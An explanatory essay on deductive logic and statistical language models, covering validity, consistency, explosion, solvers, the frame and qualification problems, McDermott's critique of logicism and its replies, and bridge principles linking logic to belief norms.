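# The role of deductive logic in constraining and auditing statistical AI systems

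## What does deductive logic require, and how can a language model be coherent without it?

Deductive logic is the study of which conclusions follow from which premises. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, drawing each piece according to probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Although training gives a model only tendencies, not exceptionless rules like those of logic, current models produce mostly coherent text. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed using logic to set a standard for these models, expose their contradictions, restrict their output, or certify their answers. An older programme, logicism, went further and tried to build intelligence out of logical formulas. To judge any of these proposals, we need to know something about what logic requires and how a model answers a question.

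### Validity, consistency and proof

The argument "whales are mammals; if whales are mammals, they breathe air; therefore whales breathe air" is valid, which means that its conclusion must be true if all its premises are true. The conclusion of a valid argument is a logical consequence of its premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives an argument of the same form (if we charge high fees, only the rich will enrol; we charge high fees; therefore only the rich will enrol) and adds that validity does not make the conclusion true, because the premises may be false. For example, "whales are fish; if whales are fish, they have gills; therefore whales have gills" is also valid, although its first premise and its conclusion are false.

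Most everyday inference is weaker than deduction. If every swan observed so far has been white and Smoothy is a swan, then Smoothy is probably white, but could still be black. Philosophers call such arguments inductive. Learning from data is also inductive, however much data there is.

Adding "not q" to the two premises gives a set of three statements. A set of statements is logically consistent when all its members can be true together, which can be checked here by going through the cases. Propositional logic, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* describes it, studies how words such as "and" and "or" determine the truth of a compound statement from the truth of its parts. Two basic statements give four cases, and classical logic (the standard textbook system) counts "if p then q" as false only where p is true and q is false.

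| p | q | if p then q | not q |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | false |
| false | false | true | true |

No row of the truth table makes p, "if p then q" and "not q" all true, so the set is inconsistent. Any two of the three are consistent, though. The first row makes p and the conditional true, the second makes p and "not q" true, and the fourth makes the conditional and "not q" true. An auditor who compared a system's statements only two at a time would therefore miss the inconsistency. Logic also doesn't determine which of the three statements to give up.

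Deductive logic also depends only on the form of statements. If Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son, then Peter must be Greg's cousin, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers don't call this inference deductively valid, because it depends on the meaning of "cousin". Similarly, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" are formally consistent until we add the premise that no city is in both countries. Any logical check on a language model therefore needs such premises, and someone has to make sure they are correct.

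We can establish that a conclusion follows either by going through cases or by proof, a series of small steps that each obey a stated rule. One such rule, modus ponens, leads from p and "if p then q" to q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) lays out a full system of such rules and proves that it is sound, meaning that every argument with a proof is valid, and complete, meaning that every valid argument has a proof. Together, these results imply that the members of a set of statements can all be true together exactly when no one can prove both a statement and its denial from the set, so the two natural definitions of consistency agree.

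### Why anything follows from a contradiction

In classical logic, a contradiction entails every statement, a result logicians call explosion. This follows from the definition of validity. An argument is invalid only if there is some case in which the premises are all true and the conclusion is false. Contradictory premises are never all true, so there is no such case, and the argument is valid whatever its conclusion.

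Ordinary-looking steps lead to the same result. The whale premises yield q by modus ponens. From q it follows that "q or the moon is hollow", since an "or" statement is true if either side is true. But "not q" is also a premise, which rules out the first side and leaves the second, that the moon is hollow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons discovered this argument in the twelfth century, and the Cologne School of the late fifteenth rejected its last step. The objection is understandable, because the step uses "not q" to rule out q while q is still accepted.

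Logics that block explosion are called paraconsistent, and the case for them is partly practical. A large database often contains contradictions, from typing errors or from combining several sources, and a classical theorem-prover running on it can return spurious answers to unrelated queries. Scientists have also worked with inconsistent theories without drawing arbitrary conclusions from the contradictions. In Bohr's model of the atom, an orbiting electron radiates no energy, but Maxwell's equations, which were part of the same theory, required that it radiate.

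In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, a principle called explosion. A language model that affirms both q and "not q" does not go on to affirm that the moon is hollow, because nothing in the model requires it to derive what its statements imply. But if someone gives those statements to a classical prover as premises, the prover can derive any conclusion it is asked for, and the derivation will be formally correct. The premises should therefore be checked for consistency before checking what they imply.

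### Solvers and proof assistants

A solver is a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together. SAT solvers handle plain statements like p and q, while SMT solvers add numbers and other theories, so they can also reject "x is greater than 5" alongside "x is less than 3". When the formulas can't all be true, many solvers can return an unsatisfiable core, a subset that is inconsistent by itself. If the three whale statements were mixed in with a thousand harmless ones, the core would consist of those three.

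The same program can test validity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a conclusion follows from some premises exactly when the premises and the denial of the conclusion cannot all be true. To test whether q follows from p and "if p then q", one gives the solver those two premises and "not q". If it returns "unsatisfiable", q follows. The table above had four rows, but a table for n basic statements needs 2ⁿ rows, which is over a billion for thirty statements. Solvers are designed to avoid most of that search.

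A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks a proof that a person or another program has written and accepts it only if every step follows by its rules. Like a solver, it works on formulas, so someone must first translate the English into logic, which is called formalization. The check does not detect mistakes in that translation.

### How a language model arrives at a verdict

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding program draws a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a text w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, the model supplies P(wⱼ | w₁ … wⱼ₋₁) at each position j, and the probability of the whole text is the product of these numbers.

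The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pre-training, developers adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in existing text. Further training shifts the probabilities towards responses that human raters or automatic checks score well.

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) restates the pre-training objective in logical terms. It treats "this token is a valid continuation here" as a statement that is true or false. The objective then corresponds to a conjunction that the first token is right, and the second is right, and so on. It contains no "not" and no "if". A text with the sentence "When driving, it is not safe to drink alcohol" supports "alcohol" as the ending in that context. It does not directly state that "alcohol" should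 be improbable after "When driving, it is safe to drink", or that a paraphrase of the original sentence should get the same ending.

Richardson and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why such training nonetheless produces models that respect many logical relations. They measure how informative a formula is by the share s of truth assignments that satisfy it, so that the formula carries −log₂ s bits. "If p then q" is true in three of the four rows of its truth table, so it carries about 0.4 bits. A conjunction of n tokens is true in only one case out of 2ⁿ, so it carries n bits, the most that any satisfiable formula over those tokens can. On this account, ordinary text constrains a model strongly even though it never states the rules of logic. The argument is formal, and they have not tested it by training models at scale.

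To find out what a model "thinks" about whales, an investigator has to turn these token probabilities into a verdict. The simplest way is to ask "Do whales breathe air? Answer yes or no" and record the reply. Another is to read the probability of "yes" as the next token, usually compared with the probability of "no". A third is to ask the question many times, sampling a new answer each time, and count the replies. This can distinguish 83 yeses in 100 runs from 100 in 100, whereas a single run can easily produce a yes in both cases. Repetition matters more when the model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the answer then depends on which reasoning it happens to sample.

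These methods can give different results, and each depends on choices the investigator makes. Richardson and colleagues give an example from a small model, in which "airplane" has a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and about 0.00003 after "A computer is an". Both numbers are tiny because many other words could come next, so without adjustment the model would seem to reject "airplane" in both places. They therefore rescale the numbers according to how many plausible continuations there are, and report 0.58 and 0.001, which gives the intended contrast. However, their published formula, applied to the entropies they print, actually gives about 0.23 and 0.002. The order is the same, but with a cut-off at one half, the model would no longer count as accepting "A computer is not an airplane". Whether a verdict obtained in any of these ways amounts to a belief is disputed.

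### Coherence without a rule

Suppose the investigator now asks "Do whales breathe air?" and "Is it false that whales breathe air?" in separate sessions. The model computes a new set of probabilities for each question. Within each set, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so a "yes" at 0.9 leaves at most 0.1 for "no". No such constraint links the two sets, so the model could give "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the first question and 0.6 for the second without any part of it detecting an error. Richardson and colleagues likewise treat their test statements as separate local queries, and the logical relations among them enter only through formulas that the evaluator writes.

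When a user asks both questions in one conversation, the model computes the second answer from text that includes the first, which usually makes the two consistent. But the first answer only affects the probabilities of possible second answers, as any other sentence in the conversation does, so it does not guarantee consistency.

The two computations do share parameters, which come from training on text whose writers were mostly describing the same world and mostly trying not to contradict themselves, at least within a page. Statistical coherence is the resulting tendency of a model's outputs to agree with one another because agreement was common in its training text, although no rule enforces it. This tendency can be very strong. A network may even have learned an internal procedure that behaves like modus ponens over a wide range of inputs, but a learned procedure could still fail on inputs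 unlike those it was learned from. Contradictions should be more likely where the link between two statements takes several steps, or where few writers have discussed the two together. Richardson and colleagues found frequent failures on simpler relations than these, though they tested pre-trained models of at most 14 billion parameters, and larger models with further training may behave differently.

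A long run of consistent answers is therefore inductive evidence, like many sightings of white swans. It makes the next consistent answer likely, but a valid argument guarantees its conclusion in every case where its premises are true, including cases nobody has tried.

### Five jobs for logic

People who say that AI needs logic, or that it has outgrown logic, often have different jobs in mind. There are at least five.

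- As a norm, logic would say what a system ought to accept or avoid accepting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* treats a logic as a specification of what follows from what, and asks separately whether that specification has any authority over how someone should think.
- As a detector of inconsistency, logic would take what a system has said about whales and show that it cannot all be true.
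- As a record of commitments, it would keep a list of the statements that a system has put forward and must defend or withdraw, along with what those statements imply.
- As a constraint on output, it would stop a system from producing text that breaks a given rule, or hold back an answer until a proof of it passes a checker.
- As the foundation of intelligence, it would be what thinking consists of, so that a machine could become intelligent by deriving conclusions from formulas. This is the logicist claim.

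Evidence for one of these claims about logic seldom supports another. A solver can find contradictions in the output of a system that has no beliefs, so detecting them doesn't require a theory of machine belief. A norm can apply to a system that regularly violates it. A consistent record of commitments can still contain many falsehoods, and a filter that passes only consistent text doesn't show how the system produced that text. The proof assistant Lean checks proofs correctly even if logicism is wrong about the nature of intelligence, and it would provide little support for logicism even if every mathematician came to depend on it.

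Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, distinguished logic as a basis for computation, as a way of combining data with existing knowledge in learning, and as a means of reasoning about the behaviour of systems that have already learned. Writing before today's language models, he held that AI had moved past the role John McCarthy had given logic, as the basis for representing knowledge and reasoning with it. He thought that identifying logic with that one role had given it too low a priority in research.

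Darwiche's third role for logic shows that we can use deduction to reason about a statistical system that wasn't built by deduction. He describes a neural network that learned from examples, without axioms about handwriting, to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in 256-pixel images with 98.74% accuracy. Researchers compiled the network into a logical circuit with the same inputs and outputs. They could then prove, for one image of a 0, that three particular white pixels were enough to fix the answer, whatever the other 253 were. The network was tiny by present standards, and Darwiche says the compiling step is the bottleneck for larger ones.

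## Why did the attempt to build intelligence on deduction stall?

The logicist job is the most ambitious of the five jobs for logic, because it makes deduction the substance of thought and not just a check on it. John McCarthy and others pursued it from the 1950s to the 1980s. McDermott, one of its best-known critics, had helped to invent one of the logics that the programme relied on. Colleagues therefore took him seriously when he argued, in *A critique of pure reason* (1987), that logicism rested on a false premise about how much of thinking is deductive. In their replies they disagreed about what had gone wrong, and some were harsher on logicism than he was.

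### Programs that deduce what to do

In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw built the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in propositional logic. They gave it the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic, and it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter two. The program worked backwards from the theorem it was trying to prove, looking for an axiom or an earlier theorem that would yield it in one step. If something was still missing, it tried to prove that next. The rules of logic guaranteed that a finished proof was valid, but they didn't determine which steps would lead to one. Trying every possible sequence of steps would have taken far too long, so the program used rules of thumb to pick promising ones.

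McCarthy wanted programs to reason about everyday life by deduction. *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 1987) credits him with the first serious proposal, in 1958, for an intelligent system whose knowledge consists of sentences. McCarthy's example was a person at a desk at home who wants to be at the airport. From sentences stating that the car is at home, and that one can walk around the home and drive around the county, the program should deduce that the person ought to walk to the car and then drive.

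Nilsson lists practical advantages of storing knowledge as sentences. A machine can use a sentence for purposes its designer never foresaw. "The car is at home" can help someone get to the airport, but it can also help someone find an umbrella left on the back seat, while a procedure for getting to the airport serves only that purpose. Sentences are also easier to change than program code, and machines can exchange them with people and other machines.

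Logicists also wanted sentences with a clear meaning. They usually wrote in first-order logic, which extends propositional logic with names for objects, relations between objects, and the words "every" and "some". Nilsson's example is "every box is green". Replacing the word for "box" with G011 would not change the machine's behavior, so a suggestive name doesn't give the machine a belief about boxes. Logicists took their account of meaning from Alfred Tarski. An interpretation assigns objects and relations to the symbols, which makes each sentence true or false. Each added sentence can rule out some interpretations, and the designer keeps adding sentences until the differences among the remaining interpretations don't matter for the machine's intended use.

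In 1978 Patrick Hayes proposed an all-out effort to write down common-sense physics in first-order logic. As McDermott recounts, Hayes thought that Tarski's semantics would let researchers study many such problems without tying them to any computer program. The hope was reasonable if machines would reason by deduction, because a valid inference derives only what the sentences already imply. Two programs with the same sentences may differ in speed or in which consequences they reach, but the sentences alone determine which conclusions are valid. A researcher could therefore judge the sentences before anyone had written a program to use them.

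### A car that ought to start

Suppose the car in McCarthy's example has a charged battery on Sunday night, and its owner will turn the key on Monday morning. The program includes the sentence "If the battery is charged and someone turns the key, the engine runs." The program cannot deduce from this that the engine will run on Monday, because no sentence states that the battery will still be charged by then.

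McCarthy and Hayes had named this difficulty the frame problem in 1969. Someone has to state that waiting overnight leaves the battery charged and the suitcase in the boot, and that turning the key leaves the suitcase there too. With m kinds of action and n facts that could change, the number of such statements approaches m × n. A small world of 100 actions and 1,000 facts would need nearly 100,000 of them, almost all too obvious for anyone to think of writing down.

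In 1991, Raymond Reiter found a much shorter way for a large class of actions, using a single sentence for each fact. For example, the battery is charged after an action exactly when either the action charged it or it was already charged and the action did not drain it. This reduces 100,000 sentences to about 1,000, but the method works only if whoever writes the sentences has listed every action that drains a battery.

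Listing every condition a rule depends on is hard. Turning the key starts the engine only if there is fuel in the tank, the starter motor works, the battery terminals are clean, the exhaust pipe is clear, and so on with no obvious end. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. Even a complete list wouldn't solve it, because the program would have to establish that every condition holds before it could deduce that the engine will run, including conditions nobody has checked.

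The author might leave out the exceptions and accept that the sentence about the key is only roughly true. The program then deduces that the engine will run. If it is later told that the terminals have corroded, it should withdraw this conclusion, but it can't do so in classical logic. Adding premises to a valid argument never makes it invalid, a property called monotonicity, because the original premises are still true whenever all of the larger set are. If the program is also told that the engine is silent, it now holds a contradiction, from which it can deduce any statement.

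### Conclusions that hold by default

Around 1980 several researchers published non-monotonic logics, in which new information can remove a conclusion. McCarthy's version, circumscription, adds a condition to the sentence about the key, so that it reads "if the battery is charged, someone turns the key and nothing is abnormal, the engine runs." A conclusion then has to hold only in the interpretations that contain no more abnormality than the stated facts require. If the battery is charged, someone turns the key and no stated fact implies an abnormality, it follows that the engine runs. Adding the facts that the terminals have corroded and that corrosion is abnormal removes this conclusion without creating a contradiction.

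The same device seemed to solve the frame problem. A single default, that facts stay the same unless something abnormal happens to them, could replace the 100,000 sentences. But this default also has implications for the car.

| | Sunday night to Monday | When the owner turns the key | What fails to stay as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | The battery stays charged | The engine starts | The engine's being off |
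| Unwanted | The battery goes flat for no reason | Nothing happens | The battery's being charged |

Each row contains one abnormality, and neither row's abnormality includes the other's, so the program cannot choose between them by minimizing abnormality. It can conclude only that either the engine will start or the battery will go flat without explanation. Steve Hanks and McDermott had found the same structure in a story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots Fred. The defaults allow an outcome in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and Fred survives.

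McCarthy (1986), in *Logic in AI*, explained the failure with an example from his colleague Vladimir Lifschitz. A robot tries to put block A on block B, and then to put B on block C. It can't move a block that has something on top of it, so if the first action succeeds, the second fails. Write a₁ and a₂ for the success of the two actions, and ab₁ and ab₂ for something abnormal about them:

- if not ab₁, then a₁
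- if a₁, then not a₂
- if not ab₂, then a₂

The expected outcome is that the first action succeeds and blocks the second. But an interpretation in which the first action fails for no reason and the second succeeds also has only one abnormality. The middle premise is equivalent to "not a₁ or not a₂", so swapping the numbers 1 and 2 throughout does not change the meaning of the premises. Any method that depends only on which interpretations make the premises true therefore cannot favor one outcome over the other. People prefer the expected outcome because they know of no reason for the first action to fail, whereas its success is a reason for the second to fail. The three formulas do not include this causal information.

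McCarthy considered giving priority to earlier actions but saw that this would not work in general, because people also reason about the past from the present. Suppose the owner returns after three weeks away and finds the battery flat. A logic that avoids early abnormalities first would put the failure at the last possible moment. By October 1986 McCarthy was reporting that his group had two new formalisms that handled Fred's death correctly. The problem was evidently soluble, but solving it took a good deal of thought, even though a child can follow the story.

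Default reasoning also raises a computational problem. Logicians introduced defaults so that a program would not have to prove that there was no potato in the exhaust pipe. But a program may assume that nothing is abnormal only if abnormality does not follow from what it knows, and in general no program can always complete that check, because no procedure for first-order logic can determine in every case that a sentence does not follow.

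### McDermott's argument

McDermott set out the case for logicism before he attacked it. Its steps were roughly these:

1. Intelligent programs must be based on a lot of knowledge.
2. The programs must represent this knowledge somehow.
3. Researchers can and should write the knowledge down before they write the programs.
4. The notation must have a semantics, and Tarski's is the only candidate.
5. A large part of the thinking that uses this knowledge is deductive, or close enough to it.

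Logicists seldom stated the last step of their argument, that much of thought is deductive, and McDermott denied it. His denial also undermines the plan to write down a program's knowledge before designing its procedures. If a program's conclusions mostly go beyond what its sentences imply, they depend on its procedures, and nobody can tell whether the sentences are the right ones by looking at them alone.

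In one of his examples, someone sees an empty soda cup and infers that somebody drank the soda. This isn't deduction, since the soda could have been poured down a sink. Adding the premise that every empty soda cup was emptied by somebody drinking from it would make the argument valid, but that premise is false. Similarly, people act on plans without proving that they will work. In a third example, working out whether a paper clip could serve as a key chain takes some knowledge of how wire bends, how big the holes in keys are, and what keeps a key from slipping off.

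McDermott then considered six defences of logicism, and McCarthy answered him on each in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). McCarthy agreed with the defence that deduction describes reasoning under an idealization. He wrote that, within a simplified picture of the situation, a person does something very like proving that a plan will work. His example was measuring a building's height by dropping a barometer from the roof and timing its fall. By the formula s = ½gt², a fall of three seconds means a height of about 44 metres. But a person needs common sense to choose the formula and decide when to start and stop the watch, and McCarthy granted that fitting such a picture to the world takes other kinds of reasoning besides deduction. This concession supports much of McDermott's case, since fitting the picture to the world is a large part of common sense.

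Another defence is that the words in the axioms can have technical senses, so they need not match ordinary usage. McCarthy agreed, as long as nobody later relies on the ordinary connotations. But a better definition of "empty" or "cup" would not make the inference about the soda valid. McCarthy also endorsed, without argument, a defence of logic as the queen of the sciences.

Another defence is to add a metatheory, a second set of sentences about how to use the first, which might tell a program to check the car before planning the route. McDermott replied that there was nothing to say about metatheories in general and too much about any particular one. He added that if they could be arbitrarily powerful, "we might as well admit that we are programming after all". McCarthy also rejected this defence, because the original sentences still have to be adequate.

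The last two defences appealed to techniques that already existed. The first was logic programming, in languages such as Prolog. McCarthy called its usefulness a good clue, but conceded that it could not supply all the logic an intelligent program would need. A useful Prolog program shows that theorem-proving techniques can solve some problems, but most thinking could still work differently. The second defence relied on non-monotonic logic. McDermott objected to it with the story of Fred and the lack of any general procedure for computing default conclusions. The first objection became weaker as new formalisms appeared, but the second applies to any default logic that must check consistency against unrestricted first-order sentences.

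McDermott's examples make it hard to believe that thinking consists only of deduction. They are much weaker evidence for any estimate of how much of thinking is deductive, because he chose a few cases and nobody had counted how often people use deduction. McCarthy replied that deduction was still an essential part of the inference about the soda cup, which may well be true. A person who guesses that somebody drank the soda can deduce what else should be true, such as that the cup was full earlier, and check it.

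### Choosing which inference to draw

Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott, but traced the trouble to a confusion about what reasoning is. Reasoning is something an agent does, so it should be judged by whether each step is rational given what the agent wants and expects. Logic describes what follows from what. Doyle credits this distinction to the philosopher Gilbert Harman. The statement "the car is at home" implies "the car is at home or the moon is hollow", "the car is at home or the moon is square", and so on without end. All of these inferences are valid, but nearly all are a waste of time. Beliefs alone don't determine which ones are worth drawing, so two agents with the same beliefs could behave intelligently or stupidly depending on their motives.

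Doyle then reinterpreted defaults as preferences for making certain assumptions. On this view, the owner of the car assumes it will start because checking everything would take all morning and a mistake would do little harm. A pilot with equally good evidence about an aircraft would check, because a mistake could be fatal. Doyle held that such assumptions are easy to compute, unlike the conclusions of non-monotonic logic. He also thought McDermott had given up too much, because researchers could still specify what a machine should do before building it if they included its preferences and plans as well as its beliefs and did not insist on a purely logical vocabulary.

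In *Searching Beyond Reason*, Bobrow and Stefik (1987) argued that the critique did not go far enough. They thought logic's only advantage was that it makes soundness explicit. It does not generate candidate solutions or rank them, so it cannot drive the search for a plan. Researchers in the 1970s had looked for one powerful general search method and failed to find it. Expert systems then succeeded because of the specialist knowledge they stored for narrow tasks. Bobrow and Stefik agreed with McDermott that all this amounts to programming, but denied that programming has to be unprincipled.

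They also rejected writing the knowledge down first. In their experience, much of what an expert knows is in no textbook, and the way to find what is missing is to build a "stupid" program and let the expert watch it go wrong. McDermott worried that a program might have to store each fact twice, once in a form suited to fast special-purpose methods and once as a sentence for deduction. This did not trouble them, because a program could translate one form into the other. The paper-clip question, for instance, might be easier to settle with a three-dimensional geometric model than with sentences. They reserved logic for showing people the assumptions and steps by which a finished line of reasoning reaches its result.

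### Facts that contradict each other

Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, argued that the root problem was inconsistency, whereas the six defences and McDermott's answers to them all concerned what deduction leaves out. An organization's knowledge conflicts because it comes from many people at different times and places. Hewitt described this knowledge as a large collection of microtheories, which are small idealized models such as a spreadsheet of projected sales or a simulation of a circuit. Each should be internally consistent, but they contradict one another. One microtheory might imply that the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant would be safe on 1 July 1987, and another that it would not. Deduction is powerful within each microtheory, but it does not determine which one to act on. Hewitt proposed making that decision through organized debate and negotiation,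 with a record of how people reached it.

Hewitt doubted that knowledge about any physical object could be put into consistent axioms. That seems too strong, because a machine can consistently record that one microtheory predicts a plant will be safe and another predicts it will be dangerous. But Hewitt is right that no further deduction from that record would determine whether to run the plant.

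Inconsistency also damages the account of meaning that attracted people to logic. *Rigor mortis* (Birnbaum, 1991) points out that no interpretation makes every belief in an inconsistent set true. On Tarski's semantics, a knowledge base with a single contradictory entry is therefore as meaningless as gibberish. Yet people hold conflicting beliefs, for example about difficult moral questions, and nobody concludes that they believe nothing in particular. Birnbaum proposed instead that a representation gets its meaning from its role in an agent's thinking, perception and action. He accepted that this rules out specifying what a machine knows independently of what it does, which Hayes had hoped to do.

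### What counted as logicism

Israel (1987) began his reply, *On McDermott's First Critique*, by asking what logicism is, and how much McDermott damaged it depends on the answer. Doyle took logicism to include the view that most reasoning is deductive, while McCarthy claimed only that deduction plays a significant role. Nilsson stated the logical approach as three theses: intelligent machines will have knowledge, the most versatile ones will have it as sentences, and the language of those sentences must be at least as expressive as first-order logic. None of the three mentions deduction, and Nilsson allowed for other types of inference. The soda cup example does not undermine a position as modest as his. But people who hold that position can't also promise that researchers will be able to judge the sentences without considering the program, because that promise depended on deduction.

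In his reply to McDermott, McCarthy admitted that nobody had yet managed to write down what people know separately from how they use it, that serious problems remained even in toy worlds, and that Hayes's particular approach to physics was on the wrong track. He was not discouraged, since he had never expected the work to be easy, and he called logic "the only game in town". He wrote that anyone who wanted to beat the logicists would have to find a much better method that was not just logic in disguise. Birnbaum, writing about Tarski's semantics, answered this kind of argument by saying that the absence of an alternative does not make a bad theory good. That is correct, but it was reasonable for McCarthy to keep working on logic while it had no rival.

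### Dreyfus and know-how

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been predicting failure since 1965, and his criticism went beyond deduction. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) argued that common sense is mostly skill in dealing with things and people, which no store of facts and rules could capture. A beginner at chess follows rules about material and control of the centre, whereas a grandmaster looks at the board and sees what to do. Defenders of symbolic AI replied that the grandmaster must be applying the rules unconsciously. Dreyfus compared this to supposing that a cyclist who learned with training wheels must still be using invisible ones.

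This comparison shows that the grandmaster need not be using rules, but it doesn't show that no rules are involved. How expertise feels is weak evidence about the mechanism behind it. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had accused Dreyfus of treating a failure to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could. Dreyfus conceded in 1992 that nobody had proved intelligence from facts and rules to be impossible. By then he could point to neural networks that learn from examples as an answer to what else intelligence could be.

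### If the facts had been free

Some of these objections apply only to hand-written knowledge, and would weaken or disappear if a machine could obtain true everyday sentences, already in first-order logic, without anyone having to write them. This is less fanciful than it was in 1987, since language models can now produce such sentences in bulk, though not reliably. Nobody would have to state what each action leaves unchanged. It would also remove much of Bobrow and Stefik's complaint about writing knowledge down from an armchair, as well as Dreyfus's doubt that anyone could make the background of human life explicit. It would not affect Dreyfus's claim that skill does not consist of sentences at all.

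Even if facts took no effort to collect, they would not help the car's owner very much unless they included the state of the exhaust pipe that morning. People have to withdraw conclusions because they act on partial information, however many general truths they know. The inference from the soda cup would still go beyond its premises, and an agent would still have to pick the few useful consequences from an endless number. These objections apply to deduction as a complete mechanism of thought, wherever its premises come from. Deduction could still be one component among others, which is all that McCarthy's notes claim for it in the case of the soda cup.

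Inconsistency is harder to classify. If all the free sentences were true, they would be consistent, and both Hewitt's problem and Birnbaum's would disappear. But a machine that learned its sentences from many human sources would also pick up the disagreements among those sources.

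## In what sense does logic tell anyone what to believe?

Doyle's reply to McDermott relied on Gilbert Harman's distinction between logic and reasoning. If Harman is right, a valid argument doesn't by itself settle what anyone should believe. Yet people criticize one another for contradicting themselves and for refusing to accept what their own beliefs imply, and the criticism often seems fair. Philosophers have found it hard to state the rule that such people break. Some hold that a mind not bound by logic at all would not be thinking, while others hold that logic governs public debate first and private belief only indirectly. Most of the discussion, though, has been about the beliefs of a single reasoner.

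### Two norms that seem obvious

Suppose Maria believes that today is a weekday, and that if today is a weekday, the library is open. Two norms seem to apply to her:

- **The implication norm:** if your beliefs logically imply a statement, you ought to believe that statement.
- **The consistency norm:** you ought not to have logically inconsistent beliefs.

The first implies that Maria ought to believe the library is open. She would break the second if she kept both beliefs and also believed the library is closed.

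Someone who believed every statement would satisfy the implication norm but violate the consistency norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that in classical logic the implication norm still leads to the consistency norm, given two assumptions: nobody can both believe and disbelieve the same statement, and disbelieving a statement is the same as believing its denial. If a person's beliefs are inconsistent, all but one of them together imply the denial of the remaining one. The implication norm then requires her to disbelieve something she already believes, which the first assumption rules out.

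### Harman's objections

Maria walks to the library and finds it closed. Her two beliefs still imply that it is open, but she should not believe that. She should give up one of those beliefs, perhaps after remembering that today is a public holiday. John Broome noticed a simpler problem, which philosophers call bootstrapping. Every statement implies itself, so the implication norm requires people to believe whatever they already believe. A man whose horoscope convinces him that he will win the lottery would therefore be obliged to believe it.

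Harman also objected that most logical consequences of a belief are clutter, the point Doyle had made about machines. In *The Normative Role of Logic* (Field and Milne, 2009), Hartry Field gives the example that "the earth is round" implies "either the earth is round or there are now Martian elephants in Times Square".

Other consequences are interesting but too hard to derive. Someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic may want to know whether a theorem is true even though its shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. If people are only obliged to do what they can do, she is not obliged to believe it. Avoiding inconsistency can be just as hard. Before Giuseppe Peano constructed a continuous curve that passes through every point of a solid square, any rational person would have believed that no such curve could exist. Field points out that this belief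 was eminently rational even though it was inconsistent with background assumptions about sets.

The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, raises a different difficulty. Suppose a historian has carefully researched each of the 300 claims in her book and has good reason to believe each one. She also knows that books of this length nearly always contain a mistake, so she writes in the preface that hers does. Her 301 beliefs cannot all be true, but each is reasonable, and it would be odd to drop one merely to restore consistency. The case also counts against the implication norm, because the 300 claims together imply that the book has no mistakes, and she should not believe that. More memory or computing power would not help her, because she already sees the inconsistency.

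Harman concluded that logic is a science like any other, with the aim of discovering which forms of argument preserve truth. Rational people try to get this right, but they also try to get physics and sociology right. On his view, logic has no closer connection to rationality than those subjects do.

### MacFarlane's bridge principles

Anyone who disagrees with Harman needs a bridge principle, a statement that links a fact about logical consequence to a norm about what someone should believe. The implication norm is a bridge principle, though a bad one. In a 2004 conference paper, John MacFarlane mapped the alternatives. They all have the form "if A₁, …, Aₙ imply C, then …", followed by a norm about the person's attitudes to those statements. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, three choices determine the norm:

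- **Strength.** The person ought to comply, may comply, or only has a reason to comply. Other reasons can outweigh a reason, but an "ought" in this sense is strict.
- **Attitude to the conclusion.** The norm concerns either believing the conclusion or merely not disbelieving it. Someone who has never considered a statement neither believes nor disbelieves it.
- **Scope.** The "ought", "may" or "reason" can cover only the attitude to the conclusion, the whole conditional, or each side of the conditional separately.

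Combining three strengths, two attitudes and three scopes gives 18 principles. Each can apply either to all implications or only to those the person knows about, which makes 36. Skovgaard Olsen attributes them to MacFarlane in *Logical Omniscience and Acknowledged vs. Consequential Commitments*.

The differences in scope are easiest to see in Maria's case, with "ought" and "believe" held fixed.

| Scope | What it means for Maria |
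|---|---|
| Narrow | If Maria believes the premises, she ought to believe that the library is open. |
| Wide | Maria ought to make it the case that, if she believes the premises, she believes that the library is open. |
| Both sides | If Maria ought to believe the premises, she ought to believe that the library is open. |

The narrow-scope version is the implication norm again. If Maria believes the premises, she ought to believe the conclusion, however foolish it was to believe the premises. The wide-scope version applies to her combination of beliefs. She either believes or doesn't believe each of the two premises and the conclusion, which gives eight combinations. The norm forbids only the one in which she believes both premises but not the conclusion. She can comply by accepting the conclusion or by dropping either premise.

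The norm can't be more specific than this, because an argument's validity rules out only the case where all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. To find out which statement is false, Maria needs other evidence, such as a holiday notice on the library door. Wide scope also prevents bootstrapping. Since every statement implies itself, the norm forbids the man with the horoscope only to both believe and not believe that he will win, which is impossible anyway.

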